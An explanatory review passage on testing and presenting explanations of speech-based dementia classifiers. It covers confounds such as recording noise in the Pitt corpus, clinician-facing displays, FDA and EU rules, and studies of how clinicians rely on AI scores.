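An explanation of a trained model should change if someone replaces the model's weights with random numbers. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) reports that Adebayo and colleagues found some popular heat maps hardly changed. Such a map reflects the input more than the model. For example, a speech heat map that followed loudness would highlight the same vowels whatever the classifier had learned.

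A related test is to retrain the model on shuffled diagnoses. The explanation should again change, because the new model could not learn from them what distinguishes patients from healthy people. Reviewers can test a report written by a language model in a similar way, by shuffling the SHAP values in the prompt. If the report still gives the same reasons, the language model probably took them from the transcript or the predicted class.

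*Listenable Maps for Audio Classifiers* reports that its explanations broke down when the model's weights were randomised, as they should. Passing this test is only a minimum requirement, since an explanation can depend on the weights and still misidentify the feature that mattered.

### The silence in the Pitt recordings

Researchers use the name "Clever Hans" for models that get the right answer from an unintended clue, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's unconscious body language. *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2024) reports a case in the Pitt corpus.

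Researchers trained wav2vec 2.0 to distinguish people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy people by their spoken descriptions of the Cookie Theft picture. They became suspicious when its accuracy on the original Pitt recordings was 97.2%, far higher than on ADReSS and ADReSSo, which contain cleaned versions of Pitt recordings. They then trained it on the patients' speech alone and tested it on the interviewers' speech. It still identified the patient's diagnosis 83.1% of the time, compared with 64.1% on a set of Mandarin recordings.

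Finally, they extracted each person's silences, joined them into a single clip and trained the model on up to 35 seconds of it.

| Recordings | Whole recording | Patient's speech | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, after the team's cleaning | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | not tested | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | not tested | 61.3% |
| Mandarin, original | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |
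| Mandarin, after the team's cleaning | 80.7% | 74.8% | 58.8% |

Silence was more informative than speech in the original Pitt recordings. After the team reduced steady background noise and evened out the volume, accuracy on silence fell to 63.1%. About 63% of the selected Pitt speakers had Alzheimer's disease, so a program could do as well by giving everyone that diagnosis.

Long pauses can't explain the 98.9%, because the joined clip doesn't show how long each silence lasted. Its total length might hint at the diagnosis, but cleaning removed nearly all the advantage without changing that length. Liu and colleagues conclude that the model was using background noise or other features of the recording environment, though they don't identify the source. Even on ADReSSo, 61.3% is clearly above the 51% expected from guessing, so the cleaned silences may still contain some information about the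 diagnosis.

### Telling a pause from the room

Suppose a heat map highlights a four-second gap in a patient's recording. The doctor plays it, hears the patient stop talking and concludes that the long pause raised the score. But the gap also contains the hum of the room, which is easiest to detect when nobody is speaking. If patients and healthy people were recorded in different rooms or with different equipment, the hum could have raised the score instead.

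The explanation could pass all four tests so far: deleting the gap could lower the score, retrained models could highlight the same gap, two explanation methods could both highlight it, and randomising the weights could remove it from the map. These results would show that the model used that part of the recording, but not whether it used the length of the silence or the sound of the room.

A reviewer can edit the recording to test whether the score depends on the length of the pause or the hum during it. One version keeps the pause at four seconds but replaces the hum with background sound from a healthy person's recording. Another keeps the hum but shortens the pause to one second. If only replacing the hum lowers the score, "long pause" is the wrong explanation.

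The silence-only test checks the whole dataset for this problem:

1. Cut out everything except the silences and join each person's silences together.
2. Trim the clips to the same length, since the amount of silence is itself a pause measure.
3. Train a classifier on the clips and test it on new speakers.
4. Compare its accuracy with always guessing the commonest diagnosis.

If a classifier given only the silences does better than chance, the silences contain information about the diagnosis, but the finished product may not use it. The information could come from breathing or faint speech that the speech detector missed, rather than from background noise. A more direct test is to swap the background noise between the finished product's test recordings and see whether its scores change.

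*Recognizing Dementia from Neuropsychological Tests with State Space Models* (2025) shows why a plausible explanation still needs testing. Adding silence to the speech raised the AUC for detecting dementia by 10–15%. The paper attributes this to hesitation and difficulty finding words, but a difference in background noise could have the same effect. One version of the model also did about as well with only the interviewer's speech as with both speakers. The paper suggests that interviewers may unconsciously talk differently to impaired people, but the model could also be using recording conditions, because the interviewer and patient share a room and a microphone.

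### Silence tests on other recordings

In *All I Hear is Noise*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) ran silence-only tests on five other collections of clinical speech. The table gives F1 scores, weighted by class size, for classifiers that used wav2vec 2.0 embeddings.

| Collection | What the classifier predicted | Full recording | Silence | Silence after noise reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | dysarthria | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.71 |
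| DAIC-WOZ | depression | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Neurovoz | Parkinson's disease | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 0.74 | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| UCLASS | where the recording took place | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.66 |

UCLASS contains only people who stutter, so Jouaiti and Ma predicted the recording site instead of a diagnosis. They could predict it well from silence alone, which confirms that embeddings can reveal the recording site. The evidence on diagnosis is weaker because TORGO has 15 speakers, which leaves about three in a test set of one fifth, and because calling nobody depressed in DAIC-WOZ would give a score of about 0.66. Jouaiti and Ma acknowledge that their study doesn't identify the sources of the clues or show that speech is uninformative. They recommend routinely testing classifiers on silence or very short excerpts.

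They also applied SHAP to a TORGO classifier with named features. Loudness measures ranked highest, possibly because microphone placement or volume settings differed. After they evened out the volume, a measure of vowel resonance and an MFCC measure became the most important, but a classifier trained on silence still scored 0.92. A reassuring change in the SHAP ranking therefore doesn't guarantee that the model has stopped using the recording conditions.

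Cleaning the recordings may make a classifier less useful on other datasets. In *Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization*, Sun, Chandra and colleagues (2026) point out that DementiaBank distributes both an original and a cleaned version of Pitt, and that studies often don't specify which they used. They trained classifiers on several versions and tested them on 56 independent Cookie Theft recordings. Models trained on cleaned recordings often did better on held-out speakers from their own dataset, but the model trained on the original Pitt recordings did best on the independent ones, with an F1 score of 0.745. Applying the same cleaning software to both the training and independent recordings reduced the disadvantage of training on cleaned recordings but didn't eliminate it.

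This is surprising because the silence problem is in the original recordings. Noise reduction may also damage useful parts of the voice, while clues from the Pitt recording rooms would help little in a new collection. A silence-only test of the new collection would show whether its groups also differ in background noise. With only 56 recordings, the ranking of the models could easily change.

Sun and colleagues also tested Kimi-Audio without training it on the task. On the original Pitt recordings, its F1 scores were similar for people with Alzheimer's disease (0.67) and healthy people (0.66). On the cleaned recordings, the scores were 0.73 and 0.45, because the model labelled too many healthy people as having the disease. A clinic that added noise reduction could therefore get more false alarms.

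Lighter audio processing may be safer. Zolnoori and colleagues found that SpeechCARE was 69.2% accurate with unprocessed audio, 69.0% with neural noise reduction and 72.1% with a filter that removed only frequencies above 8,000 hertz.

### Features that change direction in another corpus

An explanation can be faithful to the model but misleading in a new clinic. If a classifier learned from one dataset that pauses indicate impairment, it will raise the scores of people who pause a lot, even in a clinic where healthy people pause as much as impaired people. In *Why Alzheimer's Speech Screening Fails to Generalize*, Lu, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked whether 70 named features had the same relationship to impairment in four datasets. They combined MCI, Alzheimer's disease and other impairments into one group. The table shows how that group differed from healthy speakers on three features.

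| Feature | NCMMSC, Mandarin | Pitt, English | TAUKADIAL, Mandarin | Chou, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence proportion | lower | higher | higher | higher |
| Speech rate | higher | higher | lower | lower |
| Pronoun share | higher | higher | higher | higher |

Lu and colleagues attribute such reversals to differences in language, task and recording protocol. NCMMSC, for instance, mixes picture descriptions, fluency tests and conversation. The speech rate result in Pitt is more surprising because the impaired speakers talked faster by this measure, contrary to most research on Alzheimer's disease.

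In total, 59 of the 70 features changed direction in at least one dataset, but the team counted a reversal however small the differences were. If a feature had no relationship to impairment, its direction in each dataset would be equally likely to go either way, and the four results would be mixed seven times out of eight. Seventy such features would therefore produce about 61 reversals. The count shows that few of the features are dependable, but not that 59 of them really have opposite meanings in different datasets.

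Lu and colleagues then trained classifiers on three datasets and tested them on the fourth, repeating this for each dataset. XLM-R, a multilingual text network, averaged an AUC of 0.769, but ranged from 0.968 on Chou to 0.520 on NCMMSC, which is close to guessing. A training method that gives more weight to the datasets on which the model does worst didn't help, and its lowest AUC was 0.504. A classifier that used all 70 named features averaged only 0.538.

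The 0.968 should be checked separately because the team treated speakers in different datasets as different people. Anyone who appeared in both Chou and TAUKADIAL would have been in both the training and test data.

The proposed remedy combines the text network with a few named features, which the team calls evidence anchors. For each test, the software considers 24 features and chooses the four that best identify impairment in the three training datasets. A simple model turns them into a score, which the software mixes with the text network's score:

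final score = a × anchor score + (1 − a) × text score

When a was 0.5, the average AUC rose from 0.769 to 0.785. When a was 0.75, the lowest AUC rose from 0.520 to 0.615. No single setting produced both results. The 95% confidence interval for the second improvement runs from −0.004 to 0.195, which just includes zero.

The remedy can still select features whose link to impairment reverses between datasets. Pronoun share was the only anchor selected in all four tests; the others included silence proportion, mean pause and speech rate. In the NCMMSC test, the software selected speech rate even though impaired speakers talked faster in that dataset and slower in two of the three used for training. A clinic using this system would need to check the direction of each anchor on its own recordings before showing it to doctors as evidence of impairment.

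Lu and colleagues also ran several control tests that other developers could copy. Classifiers trained on shuffled diagnoses, or only on details such as age and gender, did no better than chance. But a classifier identified which dataset a recording came from with an AUC of 0.899, so the named features reveal a lot about where and how the recording was made.

### Confounds and missed cases in PREPARE

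Testing on held-out speakers won't reveal a false clue that is also present in the test set. The 43 Mandarin speakers in PREPARE all had MCI, made up 16% of everyone with MCI in the dataset, and were split between the training and test sets. SpeechCARE missed none of them, but it could have done this by recognising the language alone. Zolnoori and colleagues acknowledge that this inflated performance, so the system's AUC of 0.90 for distinguishing MCI from healthy speech is probably too high.

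All 360 Spanish speakers only read sentences aloud, so their pauses probably reveal less about memory or language than pauses in a picture description would. SpeechCARE missed impaired people most often in this group. Replacing a Spanish text network with a multilingual one reduced the gap, but it couldn't supply information that the reading task hadn't elicited. An explanation that cited a Spanish speaker's fluency as evidence of good health might only be describing someone who reads well.

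The team also studied the English speakers with MCI or Alzheimer's disease whom SpeechCARE had classified as healthy. They found no significant differences between these people and the correctly classified healthy speakers in pitch, loudness, voice irregularities, vocabulary, repetition, fillers or sentence structure. They suggest, as one possible explanation, that the disease had affected the language areas of the misclassified speakers' brains less.

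The comparison may also have overlooked real differences, because the number of missed cases was limited and the listed features don't include silent pauses or speech rate. Some similarity is to be expected, since SpeechCARE would tend to miss impaired people whose speech resembles that of healthy people. A faithful explanation of such a score would list normal vocabulary, few repetitions and well-formed sentences. All of this could be true of the patient, and the doctor would need another way to find the impairment, such as a memory test.

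## Laying out the result for a clinician

A doctor can misread even a faithful explanation. Developers therefore have to choose a suitable format, put the measures in familiar units, decide whom to compare the patient with and show how uncertain the result is.

### Formats and the questions they answer

| Format | Question it answers | What the doctor still won't know |
|---|---|---|
| Bar or waterfall chart for one patient | Which measures raised or lowered this score? | where in the recording the evidence is |
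| Group summary plot | Which measures matter most across many people? | why this patient got this score |
| Transcript with marked pauses and playable audio | Did the patient really pause there? | how much the pause affected the score |
| Written summary | What are the main points? | whether the score depended on them |

A waterfall chart starts at the model's average score and adds a bar for each feature until it reaches the patient's score. In the earlier three-feature example, it would start at 0.30, rise by 0.16 for pause proportion, 0.11 for speech rate and 0.07 for pronoun share, and end at 0.64. An ordinary bar chart shows the same three contributions without the start and end points, so a doctor can't see whether the largest one was enough to raise the patient's score above the threshold.

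A group summary plot has a row for each feature and, in each row, a dot for each person. The dot's position gives the person's SHAP value, and its colour shows whether their measurement was high or low. The plot can help a hospital decide whether to buy a classifier by showing, for example, whether loudness affected the scores more than any language feature did. It could mislead a clinician if it appeared on one patient's results page, because it shows values for the whole group.

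Of the 13 speech studies that Shankar and colleagues reviewed, 11 used visual explanations, most commonly bar charts of feature importance. Seven studies used SHAP summary plots, four used heat maps and two had interactive dashboards. Four studies gave explanations in text, and three combined text with visuals. Eleven studies explained the model's behaviour across a group, but only eight explained individual scores. None provided training materials for clinicians, and eight did not assess whether users understood the explanations.

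Playable transcripts, which the review doesn't list among the formats, are the best way to check a pause. A line might read "the boy is on the [3.1 s] stool", and the doctor could click on the pause to hear whether the patient was searching for a word or the interviewer was talking. Linking the formats would also help, for example by playing the three longest pauses when the doctor clicks on the "long pauses" bar of a waterfall chart. A written summary is quicker to read but, like the SpeechCARE reports, may cite measures that the classifier never used.

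### Plain units and accurate names

In *Evaluating spoken language as a biomarker for automated screening of cognitive impairment*, Lima, Capstick and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on 166 Cookie Theft recordings from ADReSSo. A neural network that used text embeddings had the highest validation AUC, 0.875, but the team chose a random forest with an AUC of 0.835 because clinicians could interpret its 100 word-based measures. Most of these measures came from LIWC, a program that counts words in psychological and grammatical categories, and none of the 100 measured silent pauses.

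The team published a chart for one patient whom the model correctly classified as having dementia, with a probability of 91%. The chart lists each measure in standard deviations from the mean, which a doctor can't check against the transcript. A doctor could more easily check a count, such as "Said 'it', 'that' or 'this' 14 times in 120 words." SHAP shares in log-odds also mean little to most doctors, so a developer could draw each share as a bar without a number and print the patient's measurement beside it.

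The names of the measures may cause more trouble than the units. The chart lists "lower analytical thinking" as raising the patient's score. A doctor could easily take this as a finding about the patient's reasoning, but LIWC calculates this measure from the frequency of small words, and it falls as pronouns and adverbs become more common. The chart also lists frequent impersonal pronouns separately, so the two bars partly describe the same habit. Developers should combine such measures into one bar, as with pauses and speech rate.

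Using fewer "fulfil" words, such as "full", "enough" and "complete", also raised the score. Lima and colleagues suggest that people with dementia may have difficulty expressing complete thoughts. But the Cookie Theft picture shows an overflowing sink, so a healthy speaker who says "full" may just be describing it.

The "disfluency" measure counts "um" and "you know", but also "yeah" and "ok". The team left the interviewers' words in the transcripts because software could not reliably separate the speakers. This made little difference overall, since measures with and without the interviewers' words had an average correlation of 0.98. However, interviewers accounted for more of the talk when the patient had a lower MMSE score, so some of the "ok"s behind a high disfluency value may be theirs. A display that listed the counted words would let a doctor notice this.

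### Comparing the patient with similar people

Ideally, a measure such as pause proportion would be compared with values from healthy people of the same age who speak the same language and did the same task, measured with the same software and pause threshold. Research corpora can supply rough reference values, but each has limits.

| Healthy speakers | Number | Task | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
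| Pitt corpus | 104 | Cookie Theft picture | English only, with audio from the 1980s |
| PREPARE | 1,140 | several | clips of at most 30 seconds from ten corpora |
| Pahar and colleagues | 498 | verbal fluency and interview questions | no use for picture descriptions |
| Wei and colleagues, second study | 174 | picture description | aged 18 to 90, so few in any age group |

These research volunteers may not resemble the patients in a particular clinic. Shankar and colleagues add that pause patterns may vary with cultural norms of conversation. Only five of the studies they reviewed reported participants' education, which affects vocabulary.

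The number of healthy people available for comparison also shrinks quickly when a developer splits them by age. Suppose a corpus contains 30 healthy people in the patient's age group, and the developer wants to flag pauses longer than those of 95% of such people. The chance that all 30 fall below the true cut-off is 0.95³⁰, or 21%. Even the longest pauses in the sample would then be too short a cut-off, and the display would mark too many patients as abnormal. With 100 people, the chance is under 1%.

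Comparing a patient with people of the same age can also seem to contradict the SHAP chart. Suppose a patient is silent for 30% of the recording, healthy people of the same age average 33%, and the model's background sample averages 20%. The display would show that the patient pauses less than is typical for their age, while the chart would show pauses raising the score. Both would be correct, because they use different reference groups. Using the same group for both would remove the conflict, but if the model ignores age, the doctor should know that ordinary ageing may raise the score. Where no suitable reference group exists, it is better to show the measurement alone.

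### Risk bands and what a positive result means

Lima and colleagues sorted the model's probabilities into three bands: Green up to 45%, Amber from 45% to 65%, and Red above 65%. They chose the limits using the training recordings. They treated Amber as uncertain and calculated accuracy only for the people in Green and Red. They tested the model on 71 more ADReSSo speakers and on a pilot group of 22 people in retirement homes.

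Suppose a clinic screens 1,000 people, 100 of whom are impaired. With the sensitivity of 69.4% and specificity of 83.3% from the ADReSSo test, the program would flag 69 impaired people and 150 others, so about 32% of the people flagged would be impaired. With the pilot's sensitivity of 70.0% and specificity of 52.5%, it would flag 70 impaired people and about 428 others, so only 14% of the people flagged would be impaired. The table also shows the results with the Amber band excluded, assuming that 10% of the remaining people are impaired.

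| Group | Sensitivity | Specificity | Positive results that would be right |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADReSSo, everyone | 69.4% | 83.3% | 32% |
| ADReSSo, without Amber | 67.6% | 96.7% | 69% |
| Pilot, everyone | 70.0% | 52.5% | 14% |
| Pilot, without Amber | 53.0% | 73.5% | 18% |

A Red result could therefore mean that the patient is probably impaired or probably not, depending on which test better reflects the clinic. Lima and colleagues suggest that doctors could act on high-risk cases immediately and send uncertain ones for further assessment, but on the pilot figures, people in Red would need further assessment too.

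The pilot is closer to real screening, since nobody in it had a dementia diagnosis, but it is too small to settle the question. Only eight of the 22 participants were unimpaired, and the team defined impairment by MMSE score alone. The team also translated the transcripts of eight Spanish speakers into English before measuring them. The published confidence interval for specificity, 39% to 66%, understates the uncertainty because it reflects how much the results changed when the team retrained the model ten times, but not how much they might change with different participants.

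Amber also needs careful wording, because "medium risk" could wrongly reassure people. The accuracy figures imply that about 45% of the ADReSSo test speakers in Green and Red combined had dementia, compared with 51% of all test speakers, so more than half of those in Amber must have had it.

The percentages behind the bands have a further problem. About 52% of the people in the training data had dementia, so the model's probabilities suit a group in which half the people are impaired. A developer can adjust them for another clinic by working in odds, the probability of impairment divided by the probability of no impairment:

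adjusted odds = model's odds × (odds in the clinic ÷ odds in the training data)

For a clinic where 10% of people are impaired, this gives:

| Model's probability | Adjusted probability |
|---|---|
| 45%, the top of Green | 8% |
| 65%, the top of Amber | 16% |
| 91%, the published example | 50% |

The adjustment assumes that the model's probabilities were accurate for the training population and that impaired people speak much the same way in both places, as do healthy people. The pilot results give reason to doubt the second assumption. Even so, showing a doctor in this clinic "91%" would greatly overstate the risk. It would be clearer to state how many out of 100 people with the same result turned out to be impaired, preferably using the clinic's own records.

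### Uncertainty and poor recordings

The range of scores from several retrained versions of the model is a simple sign of uncertainty. If ten versions give a patient probabilities from 48% to 71%, the doctor can see that the risk band depends partly on chance. A narrow range is less informative, because all ten versions may share a fault, such as sensitivity to background noise.

Developers should also avoid turning speech into a familiar score that looks more precise than it is. Lima and colleagues trained a second model to predict MMSE scores, and its average error was 3.7 points on the ADReSSo test. A patient with a predicted score of 25 could easily have a true score of 21 or 29, on either side of the study's cut-off of 26. The average error in the pilot was 3.3 points, but MMSE scores there varied so little that predicting the group's average for everyone would have given an error of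 about 3 points, if the scores roughly followed a bell curve. The pilot result therefore gives little support to the team's view that the model works in new settings.

If a recording is too poor to score, the software should withhold the score and never default to "low risk". Reasons could include too little speech from the patient, loud background noise, overlapping voices or a language missing from the training data. The message should give the reason and suggest a remedy, such as "Only 11 seconds of patient speech. Please record again."

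Strict rules would reject many recordings. In the sample of PREPARE recordings that experts checked, 62% were severely noisy. Rejections would probably be more common among impaired people, who may say less and whose speech is harder to transcribe. If a second recording fails too, the patient should have an ordinary cognitive test.

The speaker in the 60-second example had a probability of 57% in the logistic regression model, just above the 50% threshold. For this patient, the first screen might read:

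> This result is slightly above the threshold for further testing. In this clinic, about 3 in 10 people with this result have cognitive impairment. The main reason for the result is slow, halting speech. The patient was silent for 18 of 60 seconds, compared with an average of 12 in the model's data. With 2.2 seconds less silence, the result would have been below the threshold. You can play the longest pauses.

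The "3 in 10" is invented. The waterfall chart, transcript and validation results could go on later screens.

### Two commercial products

Public descriptions of commercial speech tests tend to cover accuracy more than how results are displayed. The two descriptions here come from trade press coverage that relies on company staff.

Linus Health, a US company, has studied adding speech measures to a cognitive test that people take on an iPad. NeurologyLive's *Enhancing Digital Cognitive Assessment for Mild Cognitive Impairment With Acoustic Metrics* (2025) reports an exploratory study of 24 unimpaired people, 42 with MCI and 15 with dementia. Tanya Talkar, the company scientist who led it, says that pause, timing and language measures can add to the test score by showing how a patient speaks as well as what they say. Talkar also wants the measures to be interpretable and to fit into clinical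 practice without creating more work. The article gives no accuracy figures and doesn't describe a clinician's results page.

The German company ki:elements uses an AI voice agent to phone people at home and give them a ten-minute task, then combines 70 features of their speech into a single score. HospiMedica's *Automated Phone Speech Test Identifies Alzheimer's Pathology for Prescreening* (2026) reports a study of 736 people in Spain, the UK, Germany and Sweden. The score predicted abnormal levels of two proteins linked to Alzheimer's disease, with AUCs of up to 0.74 for amyloid-beta and 0.82 for a form of tau. The study's corresponding author is the company's chief clinical research officer.

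Drug companies already use the ki:elements score to choose candidates for Alzheimer's trials before more invasive tests. A single number may be enough there, because a spinal fluid test or brain scan follows. A doctor using the same score to advise a patient would need to know which of the 70 features influenced it, and the article doesn't mention a breakdown.

### What US guidance recommends

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. Its guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), explains which programs for health professionals do not count as devices. To be excluded, a program must meet four criteria, including that a clinician can independently review the basis for its recommendations.

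Another criterion probably prevents speech classifiers from being exempt from device regulation, even if they explain their results well. Software remains a device if it analyses "a pattern or signal from a signal acquisition system", which includes systems that take measurements from outside the body for a medical purpose. The FDA's examples are ECG traces, genetic sequences and continuous glucose readings, but a voice recording that software searches for signs of dementia seems to fit too.

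The guidance is also non-binding, so it doesn't legally require any particular display. Its recommendations on independent review are still a useful checklist.

| The FDA recommends | A speech classifier could show |
|---|---|
| the intended use, users and patients | "For English speakers over 55 in primary care, to decide who needs a cognitive test" |
| the required inputs and their quality | the task, the minimum length of speech and the acceptable noise level |
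| a plain-language account of the method, data and validation | who was in the training data, and accuracy by age and language |
| relevant patient information, including missing, corrupted or unexpected inputs | the main measurements, and any part of the recording that the software could not transcribe |

The FDA also advises developers to first present the information that matters most for the decision and make further detail available as needed. It mentions comparison with a reference database as one way to help a clinician understand how the software reached its recommendation for a patient.

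### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including transparency, human oversight and record-keeping. An AI medical device is high-risk if an outside body must assess it before sale. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* explains that the vast majority of these devices meet this condition, so a speech classifier that doctors use in diagnosis is probably high-risk.

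These duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed them for AI in medical devices from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines Introduces New Rules*. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026 and would probably cover an AI voice agent that phones patients.

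The rules for medical devices may change again before 2028. In December 2025, the European Commission proposed making the EU's medical device regulations the main framework, with the AI Act applying only to a limited extent. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos de productos* (2026) reported in late November that the European Parliament would vote in December on simplifying those regulations.

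Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies. Article 15 gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The word "explanation" appears in an introductory recital, not in that article. Shankar and colleagues, like many others, overstate the law when they write that it "explicitly mandates explainability" for automated decision-making systems.

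In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that Article 15 gives a person in this position a genuine right to an explanation of how the system used their data to reach the result. A complex formula or a description of every step in the calculation is not enough, because the person has to be able to understand the decision and contest it.

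This right belongs to the patient, not the clinician. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. It may not apply if a doctor considers the score alongside other evidence and makes the decision. It is more likely to apply if a clinic automatically refuses or orders further assessment because of the score. The right may still apply if a doctor signs off on the decision, because the court held in an earlier case, *SCHUFA*, that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. The GDPR also restricts solely automated decisions that use health data. It generally allows them only with the patient's explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest.

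The court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), suggests telling people how far different data would have changed the result. For a speech classifier, that would be a counterfactual, such as the 2.2 seconds of silence on the sample screen. A company that claims an explanation would reveal a trade secret must still give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the patient may see.

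## Deciding when to accept or override the score

A clinician can be wrong to accept an at-risk score or to override it. To find out whether explanations help, researchers have to give clinicians cases with a known diagnosis and count how often they accept correct scores and override wrong ones.

### Trust and reliance

Trust is a clinician's belief that the program is dependable, while reliance is the act of accepting its recommendations. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) defines overreliance as accepting wrong advice and underreliance as rejecting correct advice. Researchers can measure trust with a questionnaire, but they have to observe clinicians' decisions to measure reliance.

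Clinicians' trust in AI advice doesn't always match how much they rely on it. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) cites research in which clinicians expressed scepticism about AI advice but followed it anyway. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports a sepsis experiment in which doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the AI. The high ratings that neurologists gave to written explanations of speech scores therefore don't show whether those explanations would improve decisions.

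### Counting right and wrong overrides

Suppose a classifier labels 100 people as impaired or healthy and gets 20 wrong. One group of clinicians reviews the results without explanations, and a similar group reviews them with explanations.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores overridden | 10 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| Right scores overridden | 16 of 80 | 6 of 80 |
| Correct final decisions | 10 + 64 = 74 | 8 + 74 = 82 |

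Accuracy rises by eight points, but the clinicians catch two fewer errors. This would look like a success in a study that reported only accuracy. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) reports that most evaluations of explanations focus on understanding, trust and performance.

Most of the gain in this example comes from overriding less often. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) shows that the accuracy people can reach with an AI depends on how often they follow it. If the clinicians had picked their overrides at random, they would have averaged 64.4 correct decisions with 26 overrides and 71.6 with 14. This difference accounts for about seven of the eight points gained, so the explanations barely improved the clinicians' ability to tell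 right scores from wrong ones. If they had accepted every score, they would have made 80 correct decisions but caught no errors.

The explanations prevented ten wrong overrides but led to two more uncaught errors. They would do more harm than good if an uncaught error were more than five times as harmful as a wrong override.

The benefit of explanations also depends on how many scores are wrong. In the Chicago test, about seven in ten flags were false. If clinicians there overrode wrong and right scores at the same rates as in the example, they would judge 59% of flagged patients correctly without explanations and 56% with them. Explanations would lower accuracy for the patients whose results a doctor is most likely to examine.

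A more precise method records what the clinician thought before seeing the score. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) describes two measures based on this first decision:

relative AI reliance = switches to the AI's answer ÷ cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = refusals to switch ÷ cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong

A good explanation would make clinicians more likely both to accept a correct score and to override a wrong one. Cases where the clinician and the program agree from the start don't show whether the clinician relied on the program, because the clinician might have reached the same answer alone.

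Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that used objective measures like these to assess appropriate reliance. The changes researchers tested, which included explanations, improved appropriate reliance in seven studies, worsened it in five and had no clear effect in six. Only two of the 22 studies tested people with relevant expertise.

### What researchers have tested with speech

Shankar and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how far clinicians took part in the 13 speech studies they reviewed. They report user studies in three, two of them with medical professionals, but also say that 12 of the 13 involved no clinicians, patients or other end users in design or evaluation. The two statements can't both be right if taking part in a user study counts as involvement. The user studies collected ratings of interpretability, usefulness and trust. One reported that more than 90% of its 127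 participants were satisfied.

*Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care* reviewed 30 studies published up to February 2025. None of them evaluated their explanations with clinicians, patients or other stakeholders.

Newer work has involved clinicians, but mainly as raters. Cui and colleagues asked neurologists whether each explanation gave relevant evidence for the model's stated category, but not whether the category was right. The Haghbin and Xu teams also collected opinions, but did not compare decisions made with and without explanations. No published experiment seems to have had clinicians judge people's cognitive status both with and without an explanation of a speech-based score.

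Such an experiment would need about 390 judgements of wrong scores in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 50% to 40% in the share of wrong scores that clinicians override. If each clinician reviewed 20 recordings, four of them with wrong scores, that would take nearly 100 clinicians per group. The true number would be higher, because decisions by the same clinician tend to be alike.

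Researchers could also test whether clinicians pay attention to the reasons given for a score. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, clinicians chose a dose on their own, then saw the AI's dose, then saw an explanation of it. In ten cases, the team shuffled the contributions among the features without telling the clinicians. A similar study of speech classifiers could swap the contributions of pauses and vocabulary. If clinicians accepted scores just as readily with the shuffled reasons, the explanations would be making the scores more convincing without helping clinicians judge them.

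### Experiments in other areas of medicine

The best evidence on how clinicians use explanations comes from other medical tasks, mostly reading images. These results may not apply to speech, because a doctor can inspect an X-ray directly but has to replay a recording to check a pause.

The best-known experiment is a trial that Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan published in *JAMA* in 2023. Hospital clinicians read descriptions of nine patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians received AI predictions with explanations and 231 received predictions alone. The explanations were heat maps showing which parts of the chest X-ray had influenced the model.

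The team deliberately biased some of the models. One, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, from a baseline of about 73%. The figure for biased predictions with heat maps comes from *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026). The other three come from the university's account of the trial, *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* (Malcom and Smith).

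| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heat maps for the biased models revealed the fault by highlighting irrelevant features, such as low bone density in older patients, but the clinicians' accuracy barely recovered. A faithful explanation may therefore fail to protect patients if clinicians don't recognise the fault it shows. A doctor might similarly miss the problem when a display shows that a speech score depended on the interviewer's voice.

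Experience only partly protects clinicians from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. In dermatology experiments cited in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026), experienced physicians also resisted wrong AI advice better than lay people did.

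*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviews 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. For each outcome, the table covers the studies that measured it directly. "Safety" mostly means whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions.

| Outcome | Studies | Positive results |
|---|---|---|
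| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
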